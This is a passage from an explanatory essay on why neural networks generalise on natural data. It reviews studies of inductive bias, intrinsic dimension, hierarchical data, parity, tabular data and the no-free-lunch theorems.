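On MNIST, the advantage of gradient descent fell from 30 percentage points with 30 images to 13.5 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture's own bias matters more as the amount of data grows, which would reconcile the earlier studies.

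Both sides can find support in the MNIST figures. With 30 images, a random network that fits the data gets 38% of gradient descent's improvement over guessing, which would give 10% accuracy. With 600 images, it gets 83%. So with enough data, most of the improvement doesn't require gradient descent. But the random network makes 1.7 times as many mistakes as the trained one with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so by that measure the optimiser's contribution grew. On Fashion-MNIST, the contribution shrank by both measures.

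The trend has exceptions. Pakman and colleagues also tested a deeper and a wider network. For the deeper one on MNIST, the advantage of gradient descent fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6. For stochastic gradient descent, the advantage rose slightly between 300 and 600 images in three of the six combinations of network and dataset. Repeated training runs often differed by several points, so these small rises may be noise.

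In the base network, plain gradient descent did better than the stochastic version every time. So any contribution from the optimiser here doesn't seem to come from the randomness of small batches.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to ordinary networks, whose weights can take almost any value. The volume of a region then depends on the distribution from which the weights are drawn, and Peleg and Hein's dispute with Chiang and his co-authors was partly about initialisation. Binary networks can all be counted equally, which avoids this problem but also means they can't settle the dispute. Their weights are also all the same size, so if gradient descent helps ordinary networks by finding solutions with small weights, that advantage can't appear directly in the final binary network.

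During training, the method keeps a decimal value for every weight but uses only its sign to make predictions. Gradient descent therefore moved through a continuous space that the random sampling did not use.

The datasets were also small. The largest had only 600 images, 1% of the MNIST training set, and three sizes aren't enough to tell whether the gap would eventually close. The experiments also didn't include anything like a large language model. Mingard and colleagues consider the bias before training the basic reason networks generalise at all, but they think training probably adds useful biases of its own. They expect feature learning during training to be important in explaining why networks outperform other methods on large datasets, and they attribute much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 to biases from the optimiser.

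### Convolutional and fully connected networks

If much of the inductive bias exists before training, different architectures should generalise differently even with the same data and optimiser. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared a four-layer convolutional network with a fully connected network that had one hidden layer. For each of three datasets, they merged the ten classes into two and trained both networks on 10,000 images until the training error was zero. The table also gives upper bounds on the error, which they calculated without training either network.

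| Dataset | Convolutional, error | Fully connected, error | Convolutional, bound | Fully connected, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 7.0% | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 34.1% | 48.5% | 51.8% |

The bounds depend on P, the probability that a network with random parameters gives all the training images their correct labels. With m images and a failure probability of δ, the average error ε of random networks that fit the labels satisfies

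−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

One can also use this formula to calculate P from a bound. On CIFAR-10, the published bounds imply that random convolutional networks are more than 10²⁷⁵ times as likely as random fully connected ones to produce the correct labels. Spread over 10,000 images, this factor is only about 7% per image, and the corresponding test errors differ by just two percentage points. Part of the factor may also come from the parameter spreads assumed in the calculations rather than from architecture, since the spread was 1 for the convolutional network and 10 for the fully connected one.

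Zhang and colleagues, who used five times as many CIFAR-10 images and all ten classes, found a much larger difference between architectures. Their small Inception network's test error was 33 points lower than that of a fully connected network of similar size. Inception is far more elaborate than the four-layer network, so the two comparisons don't contradict each other, but they do show that convolutional networks can have quite different biases. Pakman and colleagues' random networks, all convolutional, differed less. On MNIST with 600 images, the base, deeper and wider versions reached 75.0%, 72.9% and 77.1%.

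One difference between the two kinds of network follows from their design alone. Suppose we rearrange the pixels of every training and test image in the same way. In a fully connected network, each pixel has its own weights, all initially drawn at random from the same distribution. Scrambling the pixels therefore has the same effect as reordering the weights, which makes no difference on average. Gradient descent treats all the weights alike, so this remains true throughout training. On average, the network learns to classify scrambled photographs exactly as well as the originals.

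Even before training, a convolutional network's small shared filters treat neighbouring pixels differently from distant ones and can detect the same local pattern in different places. A fully connected network has to learn both properties from examples.

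## What makes a dataset natural

If the pixels of every photograph are scrambled in the same way, a convolutional network should lose much of its advantage over a fully connected one, even though the labels and the information in the images stay the same. Whether a dataset counts as natural may therefore depend on the network as well as on the data. Researchers have suggested several properties that photographs, text and other natural data might share. A good definition of natural data should separate these data from those on which networks fail, and ideally one could apply it before training a network.

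### Labels that compress

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real datasets have low Kolmogorov complexity. For labels, this complexity is K(Y | X), the length of the shortest program that produces all the labels Y when given the inputs X. Listing n labels from C equally common classes takes n log₂ C bits, so the labels compress well if K(Y | X) is much smaller than that.

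Nobody can calculate K(Y | X) exactly, but any classifier p gives an upper limit. If its average loss on the n examples is CE nats, then

K(Y | X) / n ≤ CE / ln 2 + (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + c) / n

The first term is the code length needed to encode each label with the classifier's probabilities. The second is the length of the classifier's description, and c is a constant that depends on the programming language.

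Listing the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 takes about 166,000 bits. Suppose a network that compresses to 40,000 bits has an average loss of 0.3 nats on these labels. Encoding the labels using the network takes another 21,600 bits, so the total is about 62,000 bits, or 37% of the length of the list. If the labels were random, the probability of saving even 1,000 bits would be less than 10⁻³⁰⁰.

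Goldblum and colleagues found that convolutional networks could greatly compress the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and that fully connected networks could do the same for most of the tabular datasets they tried. They first gave every class in a tabular dataset the same number of examples, because unbalanced labels can be compressed without using the inputs. If 90% of the labels are 0, for example, they can be compressed to less than half their length.

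Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether an image network could learn from tables. They assigned each column of a table to a pixel and trained a small convolutional network on the resulting images. The tables covered subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, where neighbouring pixels have no special relationship. The networks still did well, and a compression bound like those for CIFAR-10 guaranteed most of their performance. They conclude that a shared preference for simplicity explains this almost entirely.

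Language models show a similar preference. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave each sequence a probability that fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula. GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, but GPT-2 models with random parameters also favoured repetitive sequences.

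Compressibility separates real labels from random ones, but it has two weaknesses as a definition of natural data. First, when the classifier in the inequality is a trained network, finding that the labels compress mostly restates that a compact network fitted them. Second, some labels compress well but don't suit networks. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers spend limited computation on each input, so they can't run many short algorithms that would generalise well. Scrambling the pixels also hardly affects compressibility. Instructions for unscrambling the 1,024 pixel positions of CIFAR-10 take at most about 8,800 bits, so the labels in the example would still be highly compressible.

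### Few effective dimensions

Another proposal concerns the intrinsic dimension of the inputs, which is the number of variables needed to describe them. This may be far smaller than the number of pixels. One can estimate it from the distances between data points, because if n points fill a space of d dimensions, the typical distance from a point to its nearest neighbour shrinks as n^(−1/d).

*Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* (2019) applies this rule to images and gets about 15 dimensions for MNIST, whose images consist of 784 numbers, and about 35 for CIFAR-10, whose images consist of 3,072. Halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes about 33,000 times as many images in 15 dimensions, and would take about 10²³⁶ times as many in 784.

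Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used a related method that compares the distances to several near neighbours. Their estimates depend on the number of neighbours, which they varied from 3 to 20. The table also gives the best test accuracy reported at the time. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Numbers per image | Estimated dimension | Best accuracy |
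|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7–13 | 99.84% |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 9–19 | 99.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 11–23 | 93.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 | 99.37% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 | 88.55% |

The two methods give different dimensions for CIFAR-10, but both are far below the number of pixels. Pope and colleagues checked their method on images from a generator that turns 128 numbers into a picture. When they let only ten of the numbers vary, the estimates settled near ten.

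The generator also let them change the dimension while keeping the task the same. They trained networks to distinguish pictures of two dog breeds, with 16, 32, 64 or 128 numbers free to vary. The networks needed more training pictures when more numbers varied, but enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels across made almost no difference.

CIFAR-100 doesn't fit the pattern, because it has a lower estimated dimension than CIFAR-10 but the best accuracy on it is six points lower. It also has 100 classes instead of ten, and therefore a tenth as many training images per class, which the dimension of the images doesn't reflect. Randomising the labels raises the test error to chance without changing the images or their dimension. Scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way preserves all the distances between images, so the estimated dimension can't explain why a convolutional network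 would do worse on scrambled photographs.

One can also assume that the true function is smooth, so that similar images usually have the same label. *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* derives that the squared error of a kernel method should then fall as n^(−β) with β = 2s/d, where s is roughly the number of times one can differentiate the true function. The measured β was about 0.4 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10. If d were the number of pixel values, s would have to be more than 150 for both datasets, which is hard to believe. With the estimated dimensions, s is 3 for MNIST and 1.75 for CIFAR-10.

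Low dimension and smoothness help explain how anything can learn from photographs, but they can't account for the large advantage that neural networks have over kernel methods on many standard datasets. Kernel methods can exploit both properties too, as Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) point out in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*. They also doubt that the dimension is low enough. With 43 dimensions, halving the distance between neighbouring ImageNet pictures would take about nine trillion times as many pictures.

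### Simple laws of physics

Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick looked to physics to explain where simple data comes from. In Louis's summary of their argument, the laws of physics typically select functions that are mathematically simple and therefore easy to learn.

A law can be simple by being local. Suppose a formula for the probability of a 28-by-28 image has one term for each pair of pixels that influence each other directly. It needs 306,936 terms if any two pixels can influence each other directly, but 1,512 if only adjacent pixels can. If the law is also the same everywhere in the image, all horizontal pairs can share one coefficient and all vertical pairs another.

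Simple physical laws may explain why natural data have few dimensions or short descriptions, but physical origin doesn't work well as a definition of natural data. The random-label experiment kept the same photographs and changed only their labels. One could instead label each photograph by whether its brightness values add up to an odd number. A computer calculating these labels would obey the laws of physics, but that wouldn't make the labels easy for a network to learn. The argument is incomplete without a step linking simple laws to the labels people give to images.

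### Parts made of smaller parts

A face contains eyes and a mouth, which consist of edges and patches of colour. Cagnetta and colleagues built the random hierarchy model, an artificial task with this kind of structure, to calculate how many examples a network needs to learn the task.

A small version has eight classes and three levels, each with an alphabet of eight symbols. Each class can turn into any of eight pairs of top-level symbols, each top-level symbol into any of eight pairs of middle-level symbols, and each middle-level symbol into any of eight pairs of bottom-level symbols. A class therefore becomes two symbols, then four, then eight. The network receives only the final string of eight symbols and has to predict the class.

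The rules are random but fixed, and each of the 64 possible pairs of the eight symbols comes from exactly one symbol. All 8⁸ strings (about 16.8 million) are therefore possible, and each belongs to one class. Three tables, each with 64 three-bit entries, describe the whole labelling in 576 bits. An arbitrary labelling would take about 50 million bits.

With n classes, m interchangeable pairs for each symbol and L levels, deep networks needed about

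P\* = n × m^L

training examples to reduce their test error to a tenth of the error from guessing. In the small version, this is 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples, or one in every 4,096 possible strings. A fourth level would double the length of the strings and raise their number to 2.8 × 10¹⁴, but P\* would only rise to 32,768.

The formula comes from a counting argument. Pairs that stand for the same symbol are interchangeable, so within each class they occur equally often. A learner can therefore identify them by counting how often each pair occurs at a given position in each class. A class can produce a pair at that position in 8³ = 512 ways. There are 64 possible pairs, so each can be produced in eight ways on average. Because the rules are random, this number varies by about 1/√8, or 35%, from pair to pair.

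The learner has to estimate these frequencies from a limited sample. With P examples, each combination of class and pair occurs about P/512 times at that position, which gives a random error of about 1/√(P/512). At P = 4,096 the error is down to 35%, and the real differences between pairs become detectable. The learner can then replace each pair with one symbol, which shortens the string from eight symbols to four, and repeat the process.

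Trained networks seem to do something similar. Cagnetta and colleagues swapped interchangeable pairs in the input and measured how much the networks' internal activity changed. The deeper layers stopped reacting to the swaps at about the training set size where the test error fell.

Both convolutional and fully connected networks learned the task efficiently if they had more layers than the hierarchy had levels. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (2024) reports that the constant in front of n × m^L is close to 1 for convolutional networks. Two-layer fully connected networks needed examples in proportion to the number of possible strings. Deep networks also failed when Cagnetta and colleagues trained them in a way that barely changes their features. This supports the view that networks owe their advantage to learned features, at least on data like these.

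The model does not rely on low dimension or smoothness. In the small version, every string is possible, and changing one symbol can change the class. Networks aren't the best possible learners for this model. Cagnetta and colleagues show that explicitly grouping similar pairs could identify the interchangeable ones with about √n × m^L examples, or 1,448 in the small version.

The evidence that photographs have such a structure is weaker. Cagnetta and colleagues assume three levels and between 5 and 15 interchangeable parts for CIFAR-10, which implies that a network needs about 1,000 to 30,000 images. That is comparable to what modern networks need. But they chose values that seemed reasonable and did not measure them. With four levels instead of three, the same formula gives about 6,000 to 500,000 images.

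A more general version of the idea is compositional sparsity. A function is compositionally sparse if it can be built in steps that each combine only a few quantities. *Position* (2025) restates a 2017 theorem about such functions by Tomaso Poggio and colleagues. To approximate such a function of d variables to within ε, a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of ε^(−d) parameters, while a deep network whose connections follow the steps needs only about d × ε^(−2). For eight variables and an accuracy of 0.1, that is 100 million parameters compared with 800, ignoring constant factors.

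The position paper combines this theorem with another result to show that deep networks of moderate size can approximate every function that a computer can calculate efficiently. Compositional sparsity is therefore too broad to define natural data, because it includes functions that have nothing to do with photographs or text. The theorem also shows only that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it.

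### Parity

Parity shows how much that difference matters. In this task, the label is 1 if the input has an odd number of 1s and 0 if it has an even number. A one-line program can compute the label, so the labels compress extremely well. Parity is also compositionally sparse, since combining the parities of four pairs of bits gives the parity of all eight. But Cagnetta and colleagues cite it as a task that networks cannot learn efficiently by following gradients.

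Learning whether the sum of random bits is odd or even is hard because small parts of the input contain no information about the label. Even when 49 of 50 bits are known, the last one decides the answer. A network that has learned most of the rule therefore predicts no better than chance, and the gradient provides little information about how to improve it.

The random hierarchy model includes parity as a special case. With two symbols, there are six ways to assign two of the four pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 to each higher-level symbol. In four of them, the higher-level symbol copies or reverses one of the symbols in the pair, which makes that symbol informative about the class. In the other two, it depends on whether the symbols in the pair are equal. If every rule in the hierarchy is of this second kind, the class is the parity of the whole string or its opposite.

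Cagnetta and colleagues extended this case to larger alphabets by choosing rules that make every pair equally common in every class. The error of convolutional networks with enough layers for the hierarchy then stayed close to that of guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs, particularly when there were more than two symbols.

Parity is hard for gradient descent even when the examples contain enough information to learn it. Suppose a learner knows that the label is the parity of some unknown subset of 50 bits. It can treat each example as a linear equation modulo 2, and 60 random examples determine the subset with a probability of about 99.9%. A learner that solves these equations can therefore learn parity easily.

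A definition based on short programs or on hierarchy alone is therefore too broad. To exclude parity, it must also require that small parts of the input carry some information about the label. Photographs plausibly meet this condition, since a patch of fur makes some classes more likely than others.

### Where simplicity doesn't help

Tables of customer records or electricity prices are natural data in the everyday sense, but decision trees have often done better on them than neural networks. A decision tree applies a series of tests, each on one column, such as whether a price is above a certain value. In 2022, Léo Grinsztajn and two co-authors argued that trees still outperformed deep learning on typical tables partly because the functions to be learned are irregular.

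*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) develops this explanation. In a table of data, a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, may change the correct answer abruptly, whereas similar photographs usually have the same label. Networks with ReLU units tend to learn smoother functions than such a table requires.

To test this, Teney and colleagues replaced ReLU with functions fitted to each dataset. They described each function by the heights of about 50 points joined by straight lines. They then repeatedly trained new networks with the function and adjusted the heights to improve predictions on examples left out of training.

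Ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than boosted trees on 16 tables from Grinsztajn's collection. Replacing ReLU with the fitted functions removed this gap. The best networks, which also applied a separate fitted function to each input column, sometimes beat the trees. Like trees, they learned sharp boundaries at particular values of a single column.

So by 2025 trees no longer had an advantage over every kind of neural network, although ordinary fully connected networks still trailed them on these tables. Goldblum and colleagues also mention a transformer from 2022 that achieved the best results of its time on small tables. The advantage of trees therefore depends on the type of network and the size of the table.

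This is consistent with Goldblum and colleagues' finding that labels in tables can be compressed. Their result shows that a network can predict much better than guessing. A tree can still predict better than the network. The second question is about how networks compare with other models in this way.

Teney and colleagues measured a function's complexity by how much its output goes up and down along straight lines between training examples. The simplest networks were the most accurate on some tabular datasets, while more complex ones did better on others.

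Images are a much better match for ReLU. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, fitted functions improved classification only slightly. Fitting that started from ReLU ended close to the widely used GELU. Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers found these functions by trial and error, largely on images.

Whether a dataset suits a network depends on how the network has to give its answer, as well as on the images and classes. Teney and colleagues trained networks on the same images and classes, but asked for the class as a single number, so that a picture of a 7 should produce an output of 7. ReLU networks became less accurate, and fitted functions now helped considerably. A likely reason is that a 3 and an 8 look alike but require outputs that are far apart.

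Arithmetic gives another example. Teney and colleagues tested addition modulo a number and 21 other short calculations. Networks with an activation function fitted to all 22 tasks together averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for networks with ReLU. For modular addition, the fitted functions looked like sine waves.

Parity is addition modulo 2, so a single unit with a cosine activation can compute it for any number of bits. If s is the number of 1s in the input, cos(πs) is 1 when s is even and −1 when s is odd. A function that is awkward to build from ReLU units can therefore be very simple to build from others, although training would still have to find the right weights.

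### Which features a network learns as data grow

Real data often contain several features that predict the label. Teney and colleagues trained networks on pictures that combined an MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, either of which was enough to determine the label. The ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit. When the digit no longer matched the label, their accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing.

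Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict how such preferences change with more data. They assume that a network chooses the feature that gives the shortest description of the training labels:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × average bits per label under that rule

where N is the number of training examples. A simple but unreliable rule is cheap to describe, but each label then costs more.

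For example, suppose a rule based on colour takes 50 bits to describe and predicts the label 75% of the time, so encoding each label takes another 0.81 bits. A rule based on a digit's shape takes 4,000 bits to describe but only 0.05 bits per label. The colour rule gives the shorter total description up to about 5,200 examples, and the shape rule does after that.

Marty and colleagues tested the idea on coloured pictures of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell whether the digit was at least 5. To measure the complexity of a feature, they shuffled all the other features and calculated the regret from networks trained on more and more examples, as Yang and colleagues did in their study of compression. By this measure, a feature is simple if the network learns it from few examples.

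In one experiment, colour indicated the correct label 75% of the time, and shape always did. As predicted, networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on more.

In another experiment, shape predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time. The pictures came from two sources with opposite colour codes, and each picture had one of its source's 50 patterns along the edge. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could tell which colour code applied and use it to predict every label. Networks relied on shape when they had a moderate number of examples and switched to the patterns when they had enough. Switching to the patterns improves predictions on new pictures from the same sources but could ruin them on pictures with unfamiliar patterns.

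Across all variations of these experiments, the predicted and observed switching points were close to equal, with a correlation of 0.976. Real networks moved gradually from one feature to another, whereas the theory predicts that they switch all at once. Marty and colleagues used only small fully connected networks, because measuring complexity required so many training runs.

This is a real prediction, since they measured each feature separately and then worked out what a network would do when several were present. But the measure of simplicity comes from training the same kind of network, so it can't explain why that network learns digit shapes more easily than 100 arbitrary patterns.

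### Predicting success before training

Low intrinsic dimension is the easiest of the proposed definitions to check in advance, because estimating it requires neither labels nor a network. Pope and colleagues compared pairs of classes from MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, all resized to the same number of pixels. Networks generally needed more training examples to distinguish pairs from datasets with higher estimated dimensions, though the order of the datasets sometimes changed when there were few examples. They conclude that dimension matters but that other properties do too. Because the estimate doesn't depend on the labels, it can't be used to predict that a network will fail to generalise when they are random.

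For kernel methods, one can do better by using the labels. With n examples, a kernel method learns roughly the n components of the true function that it picks up most easily, and its error comes from the rest. *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* estimates these components from labelled images and uses them to predict how fast the error should fall as n grows. The predicted exponents were 0.36 for MNIST and 0.07 for CIFAR-10, close to the measured values of about 0.4 and 0.1. Random labels would be spread evenly over the components, so the same calculation would correctly predict that the method learns nothing. But the calculation assumes a fixed kernel, so it doesn't cover networks that learn their own features.

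The random hierarchy model does cover such networks, and it predicts before training starts how many examples they need. Applying the prediction to photographs or text, however, would require measuring how many levels and interchangeable parts they have. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest testing the idea on language by checking whether a model's internal activity stops changing when one swaps synonyms.

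The other definitions mostly describe a network's success after it has been trained. Physical origin and compositional sparsity don't give a number for a new dataset, and Goldblum and colleagues first trained networks on the labels to show that the labels compress. Teney and colleagues had to train many networks to find the right level of complexity for each table. They say it would be extremely useful to predict, before training, whether an architecture suits a dataset, but they leave this as an open problem.

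## Why the second question is harder

One well-understood example can show how an overparametrised model can generalise, but explaining why neural networks do so on natural data takes more. One can extend Murfet's remark that nobody knows what sets networks apart, or what "natural" means, into an argument with four premises:

1. An answer must use some fact about neural networks that doesn't hold for singular models in general.
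2. It must say what natural data are without defining them as the data that networks learn well.
3. It must show that the networks and the data match.
4. Mathematics alone can't establish the match, because no learner succeeds on every distribution.

If the premises are right, the question is hard, though it may still have an answer. Each of them also faces objections.

### What sets networks apart

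Gaussian processes and kernel methods can also do well on real data, so this ability need not be unique to neural networks. An answer to the second question only has to identify a property that networks have and the models they outperform lack.

A bigger problem is that neural networks may be too varied to share such a property. A deep tanh network, for example, generalises much worse with very large random weights than with smaller ones. A commenter on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* added that many activation functions don't work in neural networks. Skalse replied that the activation function helps determine the parameter-function map, so an account of the map would cover it. That is true, but such an account would describe particular maps rather than neural networks in general.

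Skalse also says that research on these maps hasn't determined which kind of complexity they penalise, because the bias appears under many different measures. He expects fully connected networks to favour functions that small Boolean circuits can compute, but says this still needs to be verified. The measure affects which functions a learner favours. For example, a program that repeats a step a million times is hardly longer than one that repeats it ten times, but if the circuits write out every repetition, the first is 100,000 times as large as the second. A learner that favours small circuits would therefore prefer the function with ten repetitions, while one that favours short programs would treat the two almost alike.

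### Defining natural data

Defining natural data by short descriptions or hierarchical structure is too broad, because parity has both, and defining it by low intrinsic dimension ignores the labels. One could instead list datasets such as MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a large collection of text. This definition isn't circular, but we can't use it to decide whether a new dataset is natural.

Such a list of benchmarks is also not independent of neural networks. Researchers have spent years adjusting networks to do well on these benchmarks, and they have probably paid more attention to benchmarks where networks were making progress. Selection could therefore explain why networks match the data, because if people try thousands of designs and keep the ones that work, those designs will suit the data, whatever the reason. Teney and colleagues offer an explanation of this kind when they suggest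 that researchers found ReLU and GELU by trial and error, largely on images. But selection doesn't explain what the successful designs have in common with photographs, or why the designs people tried included a good one.

### Matching learners to data

A learner's success depends on how its preferences relate to the data. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of predicting on each of three mornings whether breakfast will be tasty. Any fixed rule that predicts from the earlier mornings makes no mistakes in one of the eight possible histories, one mistake in each of three others, two mistakes in each of another three, and three mistakes in the last. Its average error over all eight is therefore 50%.

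The average changes if some histories are more likely than others. Suppose the rule predicts a tasty breakfast on the first morning and then, each morning after, the same kind of breakfast as the day before. If breakfast is either always tasty or never tasty, with equal probability, the rule's expected error is one in six. If tasty and bad breakfasts alternate, and either kind is equally likely to come first, its expected error is five in six.

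*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives a general formula for this dependence. A learner's performance is an inner product of two vectors, each with one entry for every possible true function. In the breakfast example, one vector contains the rule's error in each history and the other contains the probability of each history. The inner product multiplies each error by the probability of that history and adds up the results.

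A network's success shows that it matches its data, but that success is what we want to explain. An explanation has to describe separately which functions the network tends to learn and how the data is structured, then derive the success from the two. Calculations of learning curves for kernel methods come close to this, but nobody has an equally general calculation for networks that learn their own features.

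### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved results for classifiers like the one about breakfast. Averaged over all possible ways of labelling the inputs, every learning algorithm has an expected error of 50% on unseen inputs. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), an overview of the field, concludes that learning is possible only if one excludes artificial cases.

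Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't accept that all algorithms are equivalent, and they argue that Wolpert never justified giving every labelling the same weight. Equal weights amount to assuming that a coin toss decides the label of each unseen input, whatever the learner has observed. Learning is impossible under that assumption, so all algorithms do equally badly.

They defend a weaker claim that needs no average, and cite a version from a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David. This version covers any algorithm that turns n labelled examples into a two-class classifier, where n is at most half the number of possible inputs. For every such algorithm, there is a distribution of data on which its expected error is at least 25%, although another algorithm makes no errors on the same distribution.

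The proof uses 2n equally likely inputs, of which the n examples cover at most half. Averaged over all 2²ⁿ labellings, the algorithm gets half of the unseen inputs wrong, which is at least a quarter of all the inputs. Its expected error is therefore at least 25% on at least one labelling. An algorithm that ignores the examples and always gives that labelling makes no errors on it. With 50,000 examples drawn from 100,000 images, repeats leave about 61% of the images unseen, so the expected error on the worst labelling is at least 30%.

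Any proof that a network generalises well from limited data must assume something about the data. Mathematicians can prove that a network does well if the data have a certain property, but whether photographs have that property is an empirical question.

Assuming that a short computer program produced the data is not enough to explain why neural networks generalise on it. A 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald also mention, shows why. Take any computable rule for predicting the next entry in a sequence of 0s and 1s, and construct a sequence in which every entry is the opposite of what the rule predicts. The rule is always wrong on this sequence, yet a program barely longer than the rule can generate it by running the rule and reversing its predictions.

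The same construction works for a neural network if one fixes the random numbers used in training. The code for training a network is short compared with a large dataset, so there are highly compressible sequences on which the network gets every prediction wrong. Nobody expects nature to produce such sequences, but they show that an assumption that the data are simple has to use a kind of simplicity that suits the learner.

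### Guarantees that remain possible

The no-free-lunch theorems concern algorithms that receive only data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods also need a model class, which the user chooses, and that one can prove general guarantees relative to this choice. Suppose a learner picks the function with the fewest training errors from a finite class F. Its expected error then exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most

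√(ln |F| / 2n)

where |F| is the number of functions. This holds for every distribution of data, as long as the examples are independent. With a million functions and 50,000 examples, the excess is at most 1.2 percentage points. A learner that picked the function with the most training errors would end up close to the worst function in the class instead. So some methods are better than others, even though none is best on all data.

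This guarantee is useless for the digit network because the class of functions is far too large. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also note that the method and the model are hard to separate in deep learning. But another of their examples applies to networks of any size. Someone trains m different algorithms on half of the n examples and keeps the resulting function that makes the fewest errors on the other half. The expected error of the chosen function is at most √(ln m / n) above that of the best of the m algorithms.

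With a million network designs and 50,000 examples, the guaranteed margin of error is 1.7 percentage points. Practitioners can therefore find nearly the best of the designs they try without knowing anything about the structure of their data. But the guarantee doesn't explain why any of the designs is good.

### What the word "simplicity" adds

Many explanations of deep learning rest on two claims: that networks prefer simple functions among those that fit the training data, and that simple functions predict better. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the second claim has not been adequately explained. The classical theorems concern classes of functions, but the newer explanations define simplicity as a property of individual functions, such as having small weights or a short description. Calling this property simplicity makes the preference sound like an application of Occam's razor, but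 the name isn't evidence that functions with the property predict well.

Simplicity also depends on the language of description, and changing the units of a measurement can change which function counts as simplest. In the linear model with features (2, 1) and target 5, the smallest exact fit had weights (2, 1). If the first feature is a length in millimetres and someone records it in centimetres, its value becomes 0.2, and the smallest exact fit has weights of about (0.96, 4.81). On a new input with features (2, 3) in the original units, the first fit predicts 7 and the second predicts 14.6, although both learners chose the smallest weights that fit exactly.

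Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that the choice of language is part of the inductive bias. One therefore has to explain why small weights go with good predictions for a particular way of parametrising the functions, not just in general.

Experiments have narrowed this gap somewhat. When Mingard and colleagues weakened a network's bias towards simple functions, its error on simple targets rose, so the bias helps when the target is simple by the same measure as the functions it favours. Researchers still need to show that natural data are simple by a measure that reflects networks' bias.

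### A simple world or simple datasets

Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three ways to close the gap, without endorsing any. One is to say that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen has proposed, as a basic principle of induction, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. He accepts that we can't ultimately justify this principle, but argues that we need one like it to explain how induction works.

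Sterkenburg and colleagues find the metaphysical assumptions hard to accept at this level of generality. They add that the success of machine learning may be evidence for a simple world, but that we wanted a simple world to explain that success. This objection alone doesn't defeat the argument, because scientists often accept a hypothesis for what it explains. A more serious problem, which the argument from physics also faced, is that simple laws don't guarantee that networks can learn the labels.

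Another proposal is that data are simple because of how people collect them. People decide what to photograph, which categories to use and which examples to keep. On this view, standardising and sorting examples somehow leaves simple patterns that a flexible learner can find, without anyone having to put them in by hand. An image classifier, for example, receives only raw colour values. The proposal is plausible for image collections, where most pictures clearly show a cat or a dog and few show something in between. It is weaker for language models, because people collect text from the internet with much less preparation, as Sterkenburg and colleagues acknowledge. One could test the idea by training the same network on carefully selected photographs and on unselected ones.

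### Photographs as a special case

The remaining proposal replaces a general preference for simplicity with assumptions that hold in a particular domain. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, do this for images. They agree that gradient descent probably favours functions with small weights, but say this doesn't explain why such functions predict well. They look for the explanation in the statistics of photographs.

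Their main example comes from the 1990s, when Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park. The strength of the brightness variations fell with their spatial frequency k as 1/k^1.81, so variations at twice the frequency were about 3.5 times weaker. This ratio is the same at every scale, so zooming in or out leaves the statistics unchanged. Converting each pixel to either black or white changed the exponent only from 1.81 to 1.80.

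Ruderman explained the pattern with a model in which cardboard shapes, each painted a single shade of grey, fall at random and partly cover one another. Brightness is constant within a shape and jumps at its edges. With a suitable distribution of sizes, the resulting image has the same statistics at any magnification. Batterman and Woodward suggest that networks do well on images because they favour functions that likewise change slowly except at a few boundaries.

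But these are two different kinds of smoothness. A photograph is smooth if neighbouring pixels have similar brightness, while a classifier is smooth if similar photographs get similar scores. A photograph could be smooth even if its label depended on the brightness of a single pixel. Batterman and Woodward present the connection between them as a conjecture, and it needs a further argument about labels.

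Levi and Oz found that the variances along the main directions of the data decline according to a similar power law in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This regularity can't explain much about generalisation, because the variances stay exactly the same if one scrambles the pixels or randomises the labels. Levi and Oz also reproduced the pattern with artificial, normally distributed data, which contain no objects to recognise.

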